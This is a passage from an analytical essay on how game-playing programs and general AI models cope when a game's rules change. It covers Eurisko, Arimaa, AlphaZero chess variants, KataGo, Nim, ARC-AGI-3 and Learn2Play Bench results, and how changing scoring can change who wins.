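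Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat said that a week would not have been enough in 1981, but that by 1982 the program had rules of thumb that carried over. If that is right, Eurisko relearned the game much faster than it had first learned it.

### Where the accounts of Eurisko conflict

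Later accounts sometimes mix up the two fleets. A forum thread, *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, quotes a magazine article in which Eurisko wins in 1981 with small, agile spacecraft. A ship list in the same thread contradicts this, since it includes 75 missile ships of 11,100 tons each with an agility of 2, compared with 6 for the almost unhittable ships. The 1982 fleet is harder to check. The hobby blog *Note to Self* (2025) gives the 1981 fleet in detail, but the blogger could not find a list for 1982.

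It is also unclear how much the rules changed. Lenat told Johnson that the changes were significant, but Pete, in another forum thread, *Eurisko and TCS*, found disagreement about whether there had been any. The game's booklet had already scheduled one change, raising the permitted technology level from 12 in 1981 to 13 in 1982 and 14 in 1983. One player says that power, and therefore agility, is much cheaper at level 13, which may be why fast ships replaced armoured ones. According to a popular story, the 1982 fleet also blew up its own damaged ships to stay fast. Lenat's paper does not mention this, and a player in Pete's thread says the published rules have no provision for it.

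*Note to Self* lists three national contests in 1981, with three winners and no play-off, so Lenat was not the only national champion that year. Its author thinks Lenat would have beaten the other two, who had conventional fleets.

The biggest uncertainty is how much Eurisko contributed to the win. Lenat read its results about every 12 hours, deleted rules of thumb that he thought were wrong, and rewarded ones he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. These figures are only his impression, and he had a reason to want the program to look capable. He also wrote that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, which is hard to reconcile with its 40% share. For decades nobody else could rerun the program to check, because Lenat kept the code private and later said he had no copy, as White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's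 source code for AM and EURISKO*. The code turned up in public archives in 2023.

Eurisko is therefore poor evidence that a program can adapt to new rules by itself, but better evidence that a program and its developer can do so together. Although Lenat knew little about the game, he and Eurisko adapted to at least one real rule change faster than experienced players did. The change may even have helped them by making the other players' experience less useful.

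### Arimaa, a game designed to be hard for computers

While the Traveller organisers were repairing an existing game, Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed a new one that people could play with an ordinary chess set but that would be difficult for computers. He began after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and published the rules of the game, Arimaa, in 2002. Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human player before 2020.

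In Arimaa, each side has 16 pieces, ranked in strength from the elephant down to the rabbits, and usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones. Each player can arrange their pieces at the start in about 65 million ways, so stored openings are little help to a program. A turn consists of up to four steps, which a player can divide among several pieces. *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (Wu, 2015) gives an average of about 17,000 legal moves per turn, compared with roughly 35 in chess. To look at every move and reply, a program would have to examine about 289 million positions in Arimaa and about 1,200 in chess.

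Having so many moves makes the game harder for people too. But Wu points out that the pieces move only one square at a time, so the board changes slowly and people can plan ahead. Captures are also harder to force than in chess, which makes long-term judgement more important.

People won the annual challenge every year from 2004 to 2014. Their lead seemed to grow during the first five years, as the best players learned more about the game. However, they faced the same program, Bomb, in all five years, and its developer stopped working on it after 2005.

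David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, first entered his program Sharp in 2008, according to Harvard's engineering school. Sharp used the same basic kind of search as a chess program. Wu taught it to consider promising moves first, partly by learning from expert players' games, and in 2015 he found an effective way to spend less time on the others. In fast games against its own older versions, Sharp gained at least 200 rating points before the 2014 competition and another 400 before the 2015 one. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning.

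In 2015 Sharp, running on ordinary desktop hardware, beat three human defenders by a total of seven games to two. Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck, but that it was at least close to the level of the top players and could still improve a lot.

No program met Syed's Arimaa challenge until 12 years after he published his offer. But Syed had aimed the rules at the weaknesses of the chess programs of the day, and only a handful of developers were working on the problem, mostly as a hobby. A large laboratory might have succeeded much sooner. After AlphaZero appeared, Syed offered another $10,000 for a program that learned Arimaa purely by self-play and could beat Sharp in a ten-game match. Nobody appears to have claimed the prize, perhaps only because no well-equipped team has tried.

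### AlphaZero learns nine other kinds of chess

Wu spent years working out what mattered in Arimaa. AlphaZero's method lets developers skip most of this work. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, together with Vladimir Kramnik, trained the program on nine chess variants, each with a small rule change, to see how each would play. One bans castling. In another, called torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares on any move instead of only their first. Other variants let pawns move sideways, let players capture their own pieces, or count stalemate as a win.

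A small rule change can considerably alter the relative values of the pieces. The researchers estimated that a rook is worth about 5.6 pawns in ordinary chess but only about 3.6 in torpedo chess, because faster pawns are more dangerous. Without retraining, a chess program would therefore give up too many pawns to win a rook, while the retrained program had learned the new values from its own games.

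Tomašev and colleagues were looking for variants that people might enjoy, so the program played against itself rather than human challengers. Probably no one could have beaten it anyway. Hardly anyone had serious experience of most of these variants, and even Kramnik was using AlphaZero's games to learn what good play looked like.

How long a machine takes to relearn a game depends heavily on its developers' hardware. In the original experiments, AlphaZero trained on ordinary chess for nine hours and overtook Stockfish after about four. But DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games, or 45,000 chip-hours in total. With ten of the same chips, this would take more than six months. After a rule change, a challenger might therefore have only a few hours before Google's machine caught up, but about six months if a hobbyist were training it. These figures are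 for learning from scratch on 2017 hardware. After a minor change, developers could start from the old network and would probably need less time.

### KataGo trains for rule changes in advance

Developers can avoid the delay if they know roughly what might change. KataGo's training software picks the board size and rules at random for each self-play game. The rules vary in how they prevent endless repetition, whether players may remove their own stones by filling their last liberty, how they count the score, and how many points White gets for moving second. Because the network receives these settings as inputs, it can learn that a move is good under one set of rules and bad under another.

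KataGo's network can play on a 9-by-9 board in one game and a 19-by-19 board in the next, whereas AlphaZero's worked on only one board size. Most of KataGo's layers apply the same small set of weights around every point, so a larger board needs more calculation but no new weights. Other layers summarise the whole board with averages and maximums, which also work at any size.

A triangular board, or a rule allowing two stones per turn, would still be outside the range Wu chose. KataGo can also make serious mistakes under a rule it has trained with, as the gift attack showed.

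### Chess without a knight

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of the usual pieces. The other rules stay the same, so an ordinary chess program can play immediately. But its way of choosing moves suits odds chess badly because it assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply. This is sensible against an equal, but a program that starts a knight down can win only if its opponent makes mistakes.

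Suppose such a program has two possible moves. One exchanges queens and leads to a quiet ending, which the program will lose 95% of the time against this particular person. The other sets a trap with only one good reply, which wins the person another pawn and then the game, but this person will find it only 40% of the time and will otherwise lose. The program assumes the person will find the good reply, so it judges the trap to be a pawn worse and exchanges queens, even though it would have won 60% of the time with the trap. Wiener's point about Nelson applies here too.

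Match results fit this explanation. In 2016 the program Komodo gave the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura fairly small odds, such as a pawn, and won 2½–1½. In 2020 it gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon a knight in every game and lost 5–1. Komodo was far stronger than either player in ordinary chess, enough to make up for a pawn but not a knight.

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero's method, has done much better by training networks for odds games. These networks have beaten grandmasters even when starting without a knight, mostly in fast games. In this training, the side with fewer pieces is the stronger player, so the network can learn which positions still offer chances against an opponent who makes mistakes. It often avoids exchanges and keeps the game complicated, while an ordinary program might simplify the position and lose.

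The program was still playing without a knight, so the improvement came from relearning. An organiser could respond by removing a rook as well, then the queen, until no amount of training would help. Whoever sets the rules can always beat any program this way, but a win becomes less impressive as the handicap grows.

### Programs that get the rules minutes before play

Developers cannot retrain a program if they first see the rules when the program receives them. This is normal in general game playing. In the field's best-known competition, which Stanford researchers started in 2005, the organisers send each program the rules of a game as a list of logical statements. The program typically has a few minutes to prepare, then some seconds for each move, and nobody may help it.

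Many successful entrants have relied on random simulation. The reversed matchstick game, in which whoever takes the last match loses, shows how this works. Suppose there are four matches left and a player may take one, two or three. The program tries each move many times and finishes every game with random moves:

| Move | Matches left | Random games won |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | 3 | 50% |
| Take two | 2 | 50% |
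| Take three | 1 | 100% |

It correctly takes three, without any training or strategy advice. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the competition three times with a more refined version of this method that runs more simulations of moves that have done well so far.

Random games are less informative when a good plan needs a long series of accurate moves, because random players almost never carry it out. Wu mentions two developers who tried methods of this kind in Arimaa in 2009 with little success. A general program may therefore play a complicated new game legally and sensibly but not very well. A human challenger who is also new to the rules may not play it well either. The person would have little chance of winning a small game, where the program can calculate most of what might happen.

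### Where AlphaZero's method fails

There are also games that AlphaZero's method can hardly learn. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis found an example in Nim, a children's game with simple rules. They posted their paper, *Impartial Games*, in 2022, and it was published in 2026.

Nim starts with several rows of matches. The players take turns removing as many matches as they like from any one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. Chess is not impartial, because only White can move the white pieces.

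There is a simple method for playing Nim perfectly, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. A player writes the size of each row as a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on), then counts how often each power appears. With rows of three, four and five matches, the result is:

| Row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 matches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
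| 5 matches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every total is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Here the number of twos is odd, so the player can win by making it even. Taking two matches from the row of three leaves rows of one, four and five, which contain two fours, no twos and two ones.

The opponent must now change one row, which makes at least one total odd. The first player can always make all the totals even again, and keeps doing so until no matches are left and all the totals are zero.

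A number's parity is whether it is odd or even, and neural networks often have trouble learning it. Changing any row by a single match can reverse the result, so knowing most of the position is almost no help. If a player can see rows of four and five but not the third row, the position is lost if the hidden row has exactly one match and won otherwise. With more rows, a player who could see all but one still wouldn't know which moves were good. In chess, by contrast, an extra queen would still be a good sign even if part of the board were covered.

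This undermines AlphaZero's learning, which depends on search improving on the network's estimates. Even an early network's estimates are slightly better than guesses in chess, but in a large game of Nim they carry almost no information, so search has nothing useful to combine unless it can reach the end of the game. The program learns the last few moves but has great difficulty extending that knowledge to earlier positions.

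Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim on boards of different sizes. It learned to play small boards well, but progress slowed sharply as they added rows, and with seven rows it barely improved. Adjusting the training settings made little difference. They argue that parity is only part of the problem, because the difficulties compound during self-play. The weakness probably extends to many other games, since the Sprague–Grundy theorem shows that every position in a large class of impartial games is equivalent to a single row in Nim.

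The failure shows that even a developer with a good simulator and plenty of computing power can't count on AlphaZero's method after every rule change. It is much weaker evidence about machines in general, because a programmer can write Bouton's method in a few lines and get a program that plays perfectly with any number of rows.

A program doesn't need to know the method if the board is small enough. Seven rows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 matches can produce only 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 × 12 × 14 = 645,120 positions, because a row that starts with one match has two possible sizes, a row that starts with three has four, and so on. An ordinary computer could classify all of them almost instantly with the backward calculation that solved the matchstick game. AlphaZero's method is designed for games much too large for that calculation, but it fails at a game that the older calculation handles easily.

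Most people would not do well at seven-row Nim either. Someone who had just learned the rules would have the same trouble judging a position and would be unlikely to discover the winning method during a match. A challenger could use Nim to beat an AlphaZero-style program, but only because somebody has already worked out that method.

### Who controls the pace

Someone who sets the rules can limit how long developers have to adapt a program, which an ordinary opponent cannot do. Kasparov had to accept the rules of chess, and IBM's team could work on Deep Blue between games. If a program needs a week of retraining, changing the rules once a year leaves it out of date only about 2% of the time, but with new rules every week it never catches up. Its developers would then have to rely on search, general game playing, training in advance on a wide range of rules, as Wu did with KataGo, or perhaps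 a model that can adapt while it plays.

Changing the rules very often also hurts human players, who get no time to practise either. A rule-setter who also competes has the greatest advantage, because that person can study the new game before anyone else sees it. Syed himself defended the first Arimaa challenge in 2004 and won all eight games. A rule-setter with a copy of the program could try out many changes and announce the one that weakens its play the most.

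Most challengers are not in charge of the contest, and other players would have good reason to object if they were. The organisers of the Traveller tournaments were in charge, and after Lenat's second win they tried something simpler than changing the rules. They told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again in 1983. Lenat had written in his paper that he looked forward to redesigning the fleet for that year's rules, but he did not enter.

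## General models in games whose rules they must discover

When the rules of a game change, AlphaZero needs new code and usually more training. A large language model may need neither, because someone can describe the new rules to it in a sentence or leave it to work them out by playing. Its weights stay fixed, as did those of the Atari programs that failed on easier versions of their games, but it can still learn while it plays because its context grows. The context is the text the model can see when it chooses its next action, including what has happened so far and any notes it has made.

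### Chess with the knights and bishops swapped

Language models coped badly with altered rules in 2023. That year, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of 11 kinds of task that models could often do. In arithmetic, the models had to add in base 9, where 25 + 36 makes 62 instead of 61. In chess, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the models had to judge whether a short series of opening moves was legal.

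GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, judged most ordinary openings correctly but did little better than guessing after the swap. It could still identify where the swapped pieces stood, so it had registered the change but failed to work out the consequences. Across the tasks, the models usually did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but relied heavily on methods that suited the usual conditions. This was good evidence that the brittleness argument also applied to general models, at least those of 2023.

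### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Wu and colleagues told the models what had changed, but a harder test is to tell them nothing. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games designed by humans. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid and has a few actions with uninformative names such as ACTION3. It must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on later levels, which often add something new. The games use no language, and according to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they require only "core knowledge", basic ideas such as objects and counting.

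Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 others, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during testing.

About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. At least two people solved each game, which is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of them. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

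The scoring rewards players for learning quickly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula. Ten people played each game for the first time, and the second-best of them set the human baseline. The foundation ignored the best player as a possible outlier. A model's score on a level is then

(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 100%.

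If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that takes 5 gets no bonus. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower the score.

Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A model matches the baseline on level one, takes twice as many actions on level two and never finishes level three. Its score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 0%) ÷ 6 = 25%, although it finished two of the three levels. A model can therefore score low despite finishing some levels, and its score can rise because it finishes more levels, wastes fewer actions, or both.

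### From under 1% to 81%

The table shows the leading scores on the semi-private games during 2026 for models connected through the foundation's own minimal software.

| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
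| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The July figures come from *Results* and the September figure from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both by ARC Prize. The December figure comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Scores close to 100% also appear on the leaderboard from September onwards, but those models ran in a different harness, which preserves their reasoning between moves.

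These figures are comparable only if the official harness stayed the same. In July, according to OpenAI, it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept a record of past moves with brief notes. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. In September ARC Prize said its "Standard harness" lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. This feature was at least partly in place before July. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread from about 1 June, mentions a change to the standard prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward.

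The harness therefore seems to have worked in much the same way in July and September. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the scores of 7.8% and 62.7% as directly comparable, which is probably close enough. In July, though, a model's early notes may have disappeared with the oldest messages, whereas according to the September description they last for the whole game. The scores from March and perhaps May are less comparable because they came before the new prompt.

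Spending also varied. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000. After Opus 4.8 exceeded this, the foundation planned a firm limit per game, but Astra's run still cost $26,098. If the limit stopped earlier models before they had finished, part of the improvement came from a bigger budget. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says there was time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, so it may also have been able to score higher than 30%.

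None of this could plausibly account for a rise from under 1% to 81% in nine months.

### Mistaking a new game for Breakout

The early failures are informative because ARC Prize records every action along with the model's explanation. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote out the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

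The most common error was to notice what an action did but not work out how to use it to win. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a picture in the corner. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action how to turn the bucket, and by its sixth how to pour or dip the paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 wasted its actions treating a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "The central object might be the ball." The Atari programs failed in a similar way, since old experience produced the wrong behaviour in a new setting. But GPT-5.5 had put its assumption into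 words, so it could in principle have tested and dropped it.

Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The game involved matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. On level two, Opus 4.7 became more confident in its theory and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

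ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to generate the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as other possibilities.

The harness may explain some of GPT-5.5's indecision. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every action because the harness had deleted its earlier reasoning, and GPT-5.5 presumably had the same problem. Forgetting does not explain Opus 4.7's error, because that model remembered its teleportation theory and held on to it.

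### Writing down the rules

Later models began to describe what they saw with something like algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 worked out equations for reflections, which no model had done before in these tests. Opus 5 also solved five public games that no earlier model had solved, four of them at or above the human level.

An equation can carry over from one level to the next. Suppose a mirror stands at column *a*, so that an object in column *x* has its image in column 2*a* − *x*, and the goal is to put the image in column 4. With the mirror at column 10, the object has to go in column 16. If the next level moves the mirror to column 12, the same equation gives column 20. A player who had learned only "put the object in column 16" would have to start experimenting again. The matchstick program also needed only one new value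 when the goal changed, but a programmer wrote that program, whereas the model has to find the equation itself.

GPT-6 Astra went further and developed its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning several moves ahead. In one note, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms it identified by their colour numbers. Another note combined a turn counter with the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and whether the player was carrying anything. When the foundation also let Astra write and run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

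With a written model of the rules, Astra could test a plan without using any actions. In a run that preserved its reasoning between moves, it used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, but Astra still usually needed less experience of the game than an ordinary successful player.

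The leading models' main difficulty was understanding how a game worked. Once they did, they usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

The foundation has not shown that the shorthand caused the improvement, because a model that understands a game better will also write better notes about it. An earlier experiment gives some reason to think that explicit rules help if something checks them. In *Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the rules of simple grid games in a formal language that a conventional planning program could use. A smaller model, trained on such games, predicted what various actions would do, and GPT-4o revised its rules wherever they disagreed with the predictions. The planner then solved 70% of new puzzles, 39 percentage points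 more than the best alternative method. When the games had an unfamiliar look, it solved 54%, which was 22 points more. However, GPT-4o had received a description of the rules in ordinary English, so it had to translate them rather than discover them.

### Had the models practised on similar games?

Opus 5's score was about 20 times that of Opus 4.8, released less than two months earlier. The Decoder suggests that some of the improvement may have come from training on similar games. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model whose developers could have known the test's format during development. They could have made similar puzzles and rewarded the model for exploring, finding the rules and recovering from mistakes, without seeing the semi-private games. Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

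The best evidence for this explanation comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though results on Witness cannot establish what was in Anthropic's training data.

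GPT-5.6 Sol's results hint at the same thing, though more weakly. ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones, but Sol scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% compared to 7.8%. It may have learned something from the public games or from discussions of them, but with so few games the difference could also be chance.

Systems built specifically for the format can score well. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, using an offline system.

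However, The Decoder reports that the foundation attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. The unusual scoring also makes improvements look larger. A model that went from four times the baseline number of actions to the baseline itself would rise from about 6% to 100% without finishing any more levels, so a smaller gain on Witness doesn't necessarily mean that the larger gain came from special training. The scoring can't explain the whole gain, though, because Opus 5 also finished games that earlier models could not.

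Some of the improvement also appears in games that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. The model had probably read a great deal about the game's predecessor, but its win is still hard to reconcile with the almost certain failure that Togelius and his colleagues predicted for unseen games.

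Training on similar games probably explains part of Opus 5's jump, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how much. The result on the less familiar puzzle suggests that practice widens the range of rules a model can handle, as it did for KataGo, but that a new combination of rules can still fall outside that range.

### Stealing a colleague's lunch

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tests learning with 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help, so a model that relies on what it already knows about offices will do badly. The games state the goal and list the available actions, and in this respect they are easier than ARC-AGI-3.

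Each model played most games five times in a row and the five hardest ten times, and the researchers repeated the whole series three times. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts, but the rules stayed the same. The researchers measured the best score, the average score, and the improvement from the early attempts to the late ones. A model that scored 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 in five attempts would have a best score of 70, an average of 46, and an improvement of 40, which is the average of its last two scores minus the average of its first two.

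They tested 11 models in the same harness, a coding tool called OpenCode, and had people play the same games. The table shows some of the results, with each game's scores converted to a common scale.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
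| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Top person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top three people | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Top five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Only the top person reached a higher score than every model, although Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people did. The top three people fell slightly short of Opus 5.5, and the top five were behind Astra as well. Opus 5.5 also had a higher average than the top person. The comparison favours people, because the researchers chose these groups by their best scores after the games were over. Overall, the best models now seem to learn such games about as well as very good human players, though people tried more varied strategies and recovered more often after setbacks.

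As on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in these games, which have no pictures and use a different kind of rule, so Astra's progress was not confined to one format.

The weaknesses resemble those from the spring. In a game about making gems from ingredients, one system running Opus 5 wrote itself a rule after one combination failed. The rule was to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. In a game about a haunted inn, a model learned which rooms were safe for which guests but didn't plan ahead, so a later guest had no safe room. Models also tended to stop exploring once they found a strategy that partly worked.

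Models learned almost entirely through what they could carry from one attempt to the next. Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points when it kept nothing between attempts, compared with 16.9 points when it had a complete record of its earlier attempts in its context. The full record also worked better for Kimi K3 than four more elaborate methods, most of which condensed experience into lessons or procedures. Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can preserve a mistaken conclusion, while a full record lets the model correct it.

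### When a familiar rule stops working

In these games the model has to learn new rules. A changed version of a familiar game is harder in one way, because the model also has to stop trusting the old rules. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues studied the decision to abandon old rules. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by reward.

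In one text game, a player stands in front of a locked chest with a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then only the hammer works. The game shows the same message whenever the key fails, so the player has to judge whether the failure was bad luck or a new rule.

Suppose the lock has changed in 5% of games. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that it has changed is

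0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ),

because an unchanged lock jams 20% of the time. This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the hammer succeeds if the lock has changed, with probability *p*. The key succeeds if the lock has not changed and doesn't jam, with probability 0.8 × (1 − *p*). The hammer is the better choice once *p* exceeds 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%, so the player should try the key twice and then switch.

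The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched tools with the correct probability. The models learned to do the same, and after two failures they chose the hammer 56% of the time, almost exactly as often as the scripted player. They adapted to evidence within a game while their weights stayed fixed, as the large models do in ARC-AGI-3.

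The models were then trained further with a reward for getting out of the room. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, they used the hammer 10% of the time, down from 22%. After two failures they used it 77% of the time, up from 56%, although the reward could have made them more stubborn, since the key usually works.

This worked only if the model already switched often enough for the training to reward it. The method compares several attempts at the same problem. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt scores 0.75 above average and becomes more likely, while the others score 0.25 below. If all four fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. When the correct switch made up 1 in 23 of the decisions after two failures in the original games, nine of ten training runs with small groups learned it. When it made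 up 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and the models became even less likely to try the hammer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict whether a run would learn the switch from the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning it when that number was about 35, and a nine in ten chance when it was about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Most runs learned to switch for all nine rules tested or for none, which suggests that the successful ones had learned a general habit of trying something else when the usual tool fails.

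The largest of these models had 85 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by 2026 standards, and the game is artificially simple. Still, the study suggests that whether a general model adapts to a changed game or keeps applying the old rule may depend partly on how often its training rewarded it for abandoning a familiar rule. A similar gap in training may have affected the Go programs, whose self-play gave them little practice with the rings that later defeated them.

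### Which premises these results weaken

The skill of the best general models is no longer tied to one set of rules. Astra played dozens of games with different rules and goals using the same weights. Luo and colleagues treat strong performance in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, and general models have now made considerable progress on transfer. This weakens the brittleness argument, which holds that a program's skill fits one set of rules and that any change destroys the fit. AlphaZero's trained network is still limited to one set of rules, and the general models' errors on unfamiliar combinations show that some changes still seriously damage their play.

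It is also less certain now that a human challenger adapts faster than a machine. In spring 2026 people clearly did on ARC-AGI-3, but by September a model was learning most levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished them. The model is still more expensive, as Astra's official run works out at about $475 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. That difference would hardly matter in a single match with a title at stake.

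Both benchmarks are turn-based, so a model can take its time. ARC Prize also points out that its games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and does not regard Astra as proof of human-level general intelligence. Many of the popular commercial games in Togelius's proposed test require fast reactions in a large 3D world, and the premise about speed may well still hold for those.

### Learning the rules and facing an opponent

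These results hardly test the premise that a challenger can find a weakness and use it, because no opponent in these games is looking for the model's mistakes. The guards in Astra's maze follow predictable patrols, so a correct theory of how they move stays correct. KataGo knew the rules of Go and still lost to the cyclic attack, because its opponent had trained to find its mistakes.

An opponent could also exploit how general models learn. Opus 4.7 treated its teleportation theory as confirmed because it happened to win a level. A human opponent could mislead a model similarly by responding to a threat the same way several times, so that the model learns to expect that response, and then doing something else at the decisive moment. Stronger models may be harder to fool, but nobody appears to have trained an adversary against Astra or Fable 5.2 in games like these.

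Much would depend on what the model remembers from one game to the next. On Learn2Play Bench, Opus 5 got slightly worse over repeated attempts when it kept no record of them, and improved by 11.4 points when it kept a full record. A model without a record could keep losing to the same trick, like Wiener's machine with its fixed table of weights. If it kept a record, it might recognize the trick after one defeat, or it might draw the wrong lesson, as in the gem game, and give the opponent something new to exploit.

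## Changing how the winner is chosen

A challenger who can't outplay a machine under any rules can still ask the organisers to count the results differently. More search or training can't protect the machine from this, because the games are already over.

The organisers might change the formula for ranking the competitors. The 2010 London Chess Classic, for example, gave three points for a win and one for a draw, as in football. Magnus Carlsen won four games, drew one and lost two, and came first with 13 points. Viswanathan Anand and Luke McShane each won two and drew five, for 11 points each. Under the usual chess scoring, all three would have tied on 4½.

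The organisers might instead change the qualification criterion, which decides what enters the formula. With AI systems this is often the more contentious choice, because people disagree about what the competitor is.

### Three programs and two champions

Suppose three poker programs each play a long match against each of the other two. Program A wins 100 chips from C, which is weak, but loses 10 to B. Program B wins 20 from C.

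| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −10 | +100 | +90 |
| B | +10 | – | +20 | +30 |
| C | −100 | −20 | – | −120 |

A is the clear champion by total winnings. But without replaying any hands, the organisers could instead remove the program in last place, recount the matches between the others, and repeat this until one is left. C goes out first. That leaves only the match between A and B, which B won by 10 chips, so B takes the title.

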